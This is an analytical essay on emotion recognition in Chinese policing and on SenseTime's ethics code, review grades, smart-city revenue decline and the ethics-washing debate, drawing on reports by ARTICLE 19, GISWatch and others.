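Critics of emotion recognition object that the software may not measure anything real, a more basic complaint than the one critics make about ethnicity recognition. In *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a study of the Chinese market, the British free-expression group ARTICLE 19 says vendors assume that facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere, that they reveal a person's inner state, and that the readings are reliable enough to base decisions on. The group says scientists have discredited all three assumptions for decades, and it calls the technology pseudoscientific.

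The human rights objections would apply even if emotion recognition worked. If software could read fear or anger, police could learn something from a suspect who had chosen to stay silent. ARTICLE 19 found that some companies marketed their products to police by hinting that they could help get around protections against self-incrimination. It also objects on grounds of discrimination, privacy, free expression and the right to protest, and wants governments to ban the technology outright. Rosalind Picard, a leading researcher in the field and a founder of the emotion recognition company Affectiva, has said that some uses in China worry her "so deeply" that she has held back on some of her own work. But she called for safeguards, which would make sense only if some uses were acceptable.

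Supporters in China argue that emotion recognition could prevent violence. Chen of Taigusys, a company with such systems in prisons and at police checkpoints, pointed to a security guard who stabbed 41 people in Guangxi in June 2020, according to the Taipei Times (2021). In the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, another advocate cited a bus driver who deliberately drove into a reservoir in Guizhou the next month, killing 21. Both men attacked before anyone could intervene, which explains the appeal of an early warning, but the examples do not show that software would have picked out either man, or how many angry, tired or worried people it would also have flagged.

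Wakefield's BBC report, *AI emotion-detection software tested on Uyghurs*, says that a Chinese software company tried out its product on Uyghurs. Clarke (2021), in *Turning ghosts into humans*, describes a man strapped by his wrists and ankles into a restraining "tiger chair" while software analysed small changes in his face for signs of anxiety or a "negative mindset". Anyone restrained like this has good reason to be anxious, so even perfect detection of his anxiety would not show whether he was dangerous.

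Companies are still developing products of this kind for the police. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a device that the camera maker Tiandy showed at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in early June 2026. Tiandy says it can measure heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen in up to six people at once, and claims more than 90 per cent accuracy. The subjects stand in front of it for about ten seconds, and the screen highlights abnormal readings in yellow or red. Tiandy recommends the camera for interrogation waiting areas and says it also protects detainees, because it can warn of a medical emergency or show that officers have left someone unattended. A doctor could check a pulse reading, but it becomes a problem when police treat a fast pulse as a sign of guilt. Other exhibitors were promoting equipment to assess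 suspects' mental state and risk level.

There is little evidence that SenseTime itself sells emotion recognition to police. On its website, the company advertises software that recognises more than ten facial attributes, including gender and facial expressions, and suggests using it for targeted advertising and consumer analysis. Recognising a smile is not the same as inferring happiness, but an advertiser who wants to know whether customers like a product will probably treat the two as equivalent. Ethnicity is not among the examples on the page, but the page does not list every attribute.

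SenseTime has also sold driver monitoring systems. In March 2019 it announced a partnership with E-DRIVE, a Shanghai bus operator, and it had already equipped 38 shuttle lines with systems that detect fatigue or distraction and sound a voice alert, according to TechNode (2019). ARTICLE 19 counts driving among the main markets for emotion recognition in China, but a system can detect that a driver is falling asleep without inferring emotions. This use has a clear safety purpose and is far removed from police interrogations in tiger chairs.

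## SenseTime's ethics code compared with its surveillance business

SenseTime responded to US sanctions partly by pointing to its work on AI ethics. It has set up a committee and a review system based on its code of ethics and describes both at length, but its descriptions leave out police customers and ethnicity recognition, the main subjects of the dispute.

### The code and its three principles

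The "Code of Ethics for AI Sustainable Development" dates from June 2020, according to a SenseTime press release (2021). Its 12 principles fall into four categories: AI ethics, AI benefiting people, AI empowering industries and trustworthy AI (SenseTime, 2021). The company published the code jointly with the Qing Yuan Research Institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The institute was not an independent partner, since SenseTime's latest sustainability report, *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), says the company and the university built it together.

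SenseTime usually summarizes its ethics in three principles, which it defines in its *Sustainability Report 2024*. "Human-centric" means protecting human rights and privacy, using technology without prejudice, and respecting differences in history, culture and development between countries. "Controllable technology" means that people develop AI, control it and answer for what it does. "Sustainability" covers society, the economy and culture as well as the environment.

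SenseTime's ethics code promises to use technology "without prejudice", which seems to rule out a camera that picks out Uyghurs. The same principle also asks for respect for differences between countries, and a company that accepts Beijing's account of Xinjiang could cite that clause in its defence. The control principle is also vague about who is responsible for harm. If police run the system, they control it, and the supplier could argue that the police are responsible.

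SenseTime's chief executive, Xu, wrote in *AI ethics* that the most basic principle is that AI "must not be limited to select communities or groups". He meant that everyone should benefit from AI, which does not answer the complaint that the authorities in Xinjiang use it on one group in particular. Xu also called it unrealistic to remove all bias, because training data can carry human prejudice and historical inequities. That is true of accidental bias, but ethnicity labels are deliberate.

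### How SenseTime reviews a product

SenseTime set up its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020, five months before it published the code. According to SenseTime's *AI Ethics and Governance*, senior managers sit on the committee with outside experts from universities, technology companies or think tanks, and either the board of directors or at least two internal members nominate these experts. The chair, Zhang Wang, is a company vice president.

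*商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), SenseTime's Chinese-language ethics handbook, describes the committee's work most fully. Since 2022 the company has sorted its products into five grades of ethical risk, which the 2025 sustainability report defines as follows.

| Grade | Which products | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | Those that break the law or SenseTime's ethical principles | Complete ban |
| E3 | Those that directly affect product safety, personal rights, fair markets, public safety or the environment | Strict review at every stage |
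| E2 | Those with an indirect or potentially important effect on the same things | Special assessment |
| E1 | Those with no obvious effect on them | Mainly self-checks |
| E0 | Those without machine learning or AI functions | No ethics review |

A review begins when a business team proposes a product, opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a checklist. The ethics team then grades the product, and the business team must redesign or drop it if the grade is E4. Before release, the ethics team reviews the product again and can send it back for changes. After release, it follows up on all E3 products and some E2 products by asking for documents and surveying customers and users.

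Software that lets police search for a face would probably be E3 because it directly affects personal rights and public safety. SenseTime could sell it after a strict review. Ethnicity recognition would be E4 only if the reviewers decided that it broke the law or the company's principles. Chinese law is unlikely to settle the question in the Uyghurs' favour. Article 4 of the constitution protects minority nationalities from discrimination, but GISWatch's *Algorithmic oppression with Chinese characteristics* (2019) explains that people cannot enforce constitutional rights in Chinese courts unless civil laws also contain them. National police standards recommend ethnicity recognition. The outcome would depend on how a committee led by a company vice president interpreted the words "without prejudice".

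SenseTime's follow-up after release surveys customers and users, who for a police camera are the police, so it would miss the people being filmed. SenseTime also has an open feedback channel on its website, but a Uyghur who passes a camera in Xinjiang has no way of knowing whose software it runs and has good reason not to complain.

Sales through third parties make the follow-up even harder. The handbook lists twelve internal rules that support the ethics system, including a code of conduct for suppliers but none for resellers or customers, who decide where the software ends up.

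### What outsiders can check

None of the three principles, as SenseTime defines them, restricts sales to police or forbids software that labels ethnicity. The handbook, which is about 40 pages long, mentions neither subject. It attributes algorithmic discrimination to human causes, prejudiced training data and what systems pick up as they learn. It mentions military affairs once, as a field where large AI models must meet both professional and general ethical standards.

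SenseTime does not name the committee's outside members in the handbook, on its ethics page or in the ethics chapter of its latest sustainability report. The handbook does name many professors and officials who have visited, given talks or joined panels. Without the members' names, outsiders cannot judge how independent they are or ask them what they have reviewed.

The handbook says that the company can reject a proposal, halt a project or withdraw an existing product on ethical grounds, but not how often this has happened. SenseTime's goals for 2026 and 2027 include publishing reports on ethics reviews and running ethics pilots in important businesses, including smart cities. The code came out in 2020, so this is a late start for smart cities, the business that caused most of the controversy.

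According to SenseTime's 2024 sustainability report, a third party audited the company's ethics system that year, including the review platform, the review standards and individual review projects. An audit goes further than publishing a list of principles, but the report's ethics chapter does not name the auditor or give the findings. SenseTime says only that it will make reasonable improvements based on the results.

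SenseTime also took part in a pilot run by China's science ministry and market regulator to certify ethics committees, and passed in January 2025. Ethics review in China is becoming a matter of regulation as well as company policy. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates rules that cover AI research and development with possible risks to human dignity or public order. State certification may show that a committee exists and follows its procedures, but it is poor evidence on whether SenseTime should supply the Chinese police, because the state is both certifier and customer.

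### The UN listing and outside trust

In June 2021 the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs included SenseTime's code in its *Resource Guide on Artificial Intelligence Strategies*. In announcing this, SenseTime said the guide "lays out existing resources" on AI ethics, policies and strategies. By that description, inclusion means that the compilers considered the code relevant. It does not imply that the UN had endorsed the code, checked whether the company followed it, or looked into its business in Xinjiang.

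SenseTime later made its code's inclusion in a guide sound more like an award. In 2023 it advertised itself as the only AI company in Asia whose code the United Nations had selected as a key reference. Its 2025 sustainability report still includes the listing in the company's history and calls it an honour that no other Asian AI company received. The claim to be the only one may well be true.

MIT relied on SenseTime's assurances. Its partnership with the company funded 27 research projects, and after the Entity List designation in 2019, MIT reviewed the relationship and decided to keep SenseTime's gifts. The designation does not stop a university from taking a company's money, so MIT's decision is weak evidence that the assurances were true. Fidelity, an investor in SenseTime, also relied on them in its statement about the company. Neither institution was well placed to find out how police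 in Xinjiang used software they might have bought through a reseller.

### Why the smart city business shrank

If the code had limited SenseTime's surveillance work, the company's accounts might show it. Smart city sales are the nearest available measure, but an imperfect one because they include traffic and flood monitoring as well as policing. The Standard's *SenseTime's loss widens 6pc to 64b yuan* (2024) says smart city projects use the company's surveillance technology. The projects' share of revenue fell steeply, but only some time after the code appeared.

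| Period | Smart city share of SenseTime's revenue |
|---|---|
| First half of 2021 | over 47% |
| All of 2021 | over 40% |
| 2022 | about 29% |
| 2023 | under 10% |
| First half of 2026 | no separate line; all computer vision is 17.1% |

The 2022 share is calculated from The Standard's *SenseTime's adjusted net loss widens 234pc*, which reports that smart city revenue fell 48.8 per cent to 1.1 billion yuan, out of total revenue of 3.8 billion. SenseTime cut the unit by over 20 per cent that year.

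The last row needs some care because SenseTime's revenue categories do not isolate its work for cities. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) divides revenue into generative AI (79.9 per cent), computer vision (17.1 per cent) and a group of smaller ventures. Computer vision includes work for many customers other than cities, and some city contracts may now count partly as generative AI. In Kunming, for example, SenseTime is building an AI centre that combines language models with a system for analysing city video, for uses including urban management and emergency response.

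The timing does not fit well with an ethical explanation for the decline. A year after SenseTime published the code, smart cities still brought in nearly half of its revenue. The company also had good reason to advertise an ethical retreat from surveillance, yet its 2023 results described the change as a "strategic pivot" towards other businesses. It had not left its city customers by then either, as SenseTime (2023) counted 163 cities served in June of that year, one more than six months earlier.

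Sanctions fit the dates better, but they do not explain why SenseTime's smart city business fell so much faster than its others. Smart city revenue halved in the year after the US Treasury's investment ban of December 2021. The ban applied to the whole company's securities, yet smart life revenue grew by 130 per cent in the same year. Chinese local governments also remained free to buy from SenseTime. American limits on chip exports, if anything, gave the company a reason to stay in surveillance, because training large generative models takes far more computing power than running most camera software. Sanctions may still have made surveillance less attractive to foreign investors and sped up the change.

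The commercial evidence is much stronger. Xu blamed the poor results of 2023 on changes in the industry and a slump in demand for smart city projects, according to Yicai Global's *SenseTime Sinks as Chinese AI Firm Posts Widening Losses Last Year* (2024). Customers were also slow to pay. SenseTime wrote off 1.8 billion yuan that year, mainly for unpaid smart city bills, according to an analyst's note in Futu's *SenseTime (20 HK) accelerating generative AI monetization* (2024). But it also collected 3.9 billion yuan that customers owed it, more than its entire revenue for the year. Bamboo Works' *SenseTime's loss widens despite cost controls* puts more weight on the company's decision to play down smart cities in favour of generative AI. Both explanations can be true, since a business whose customers order less and pay late is an obvious one to cut.

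SenseTime's computer vision revenue is growing again. It rose by 13.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, to 497 million yuan, which the company attributes to recovering demand in China and growth abroad. Customers who had bought in the previous year supplied 67 per cent of the revenue. Not all of it comes from surveillance, but the recovery is what one would expect if demand had been the main constraint.

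### The ethics washing argument

The GISWatch chapter, from the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, was an early attempt to compare Chinese AI ethics with the surveillance of Uyghurs. It names SenseTime and Megvii as companies that reportedly supplied surveillance operations in Xinjiang. It then assesses the use of facial recognition there against two Chinese documents from 2019, a draft pledge by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) and principles from a national expert committee. Both documents call for fairness and justice, and the chapter finds that the surveillance does not seem to comply with either. It concludes that the gap shows "the weakness of unenforceable ethics statements".

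The chapter came out before SenseTime's code, so it cannot show that the company broke its own rules. But SenseTime has since taken a leading part in the kind of self-regulation that the chapter criticises. In 2024 it became a deputy leader of the AIIA's working group on ethics, and the group named it an outstanding member.

Critics who accuse SenseTime itself of ethics washing have to show that it benefits from the code and that the code does not constrain what it sells. The benefit is easy to show, because SenseTime has used its ethics work to answer sanctions, explain an embarrassing patent application and collect awards. Proving that the code does not constrain sales is harder, because critics would need an example of a product that it should have stopped but did not, and there is no documented case of SenseTime selling ethnicity recognition after June 2020. They can show that the company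 has published no rule on the disputed uses and no refusal of any project. The charge is plausible on this evidence, but SenseTime's motives and the committee's private decisions remain unknown.

SenseTime's supporters can reply that the best-documented episodes came before the code. The company founded and sold its stakes in Tangli and SenseNets, and applied for its patent, before June 2020. This is a good answer to the claim that SenseTime broke the code, but the handbook weakens it as a general defence. In the handbook, the company traces its ethical principles to 2017, when it says it adopted the ideas of "human-centric", "sustainable" and "controllable" technology on its website and in its internal culture. It set up Tangli, its policing venture in Xinjiang, that November. Either the principles were in force and did not prevent the venture, or they were only words on a website, which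 is close to what critics mean by ethics washing.

It is also possible that the review system works but outsiders don't see it. A company that drops a product at the proposal stage has little reason to announce it, and naming the customer could breach a contract. The five grades, the checks before release and the 2024 audit suggest that somebody at SenseTime does real work on ethics review. But the company could publish the number and type of E4 products each year without identifying any customer. The reports it plans for 2026 and 2027 would be a natural place for this.

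Another reply is that Western companies and governments do no better. GISWatch accepts much of this, noting that a gap between ethical principles and the actual use of AI exists in many countries, including Western democracies, and that American investors such as Qualcomm had put money into SenseTime. This is a fair objection to treating ethics washing as a Chinese problem, but the fact that many companies share the fault does not excuse SenseTime's code.

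### Regulation or restriction

Xu called in 2019 for governments to regulate facial recognition instead of restricting it. The argument for this approach is that the same technology unlocks phones and tracks people in the street, so a ban would remove harmless uses along with harmful ones. The GISWatch chapter calls for a worldwide ban on facial recognition and for ethical standards for AI that courts can enforce. Human Rights Watch's narrower demand concerns sales to the Chinese police.

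Xu's proposal would work best where the regulator is independent of the police. In China, the authorities who would write the rules are part of the same state that runs the surveillance in Xinjiang, so regulation could approve the practice that critics want to stop. SenseTime has some influence over those rules. It leads the national working group on facial recognition standards, according to its 2025 sustainability report, and by the end of 2024 it had helped write 34 standards related to AI ethics. It could use this position to propose that facial recognition standards leave out ethnicity, but it mentions no such proposal in its handbook or the report's ethics chapter.
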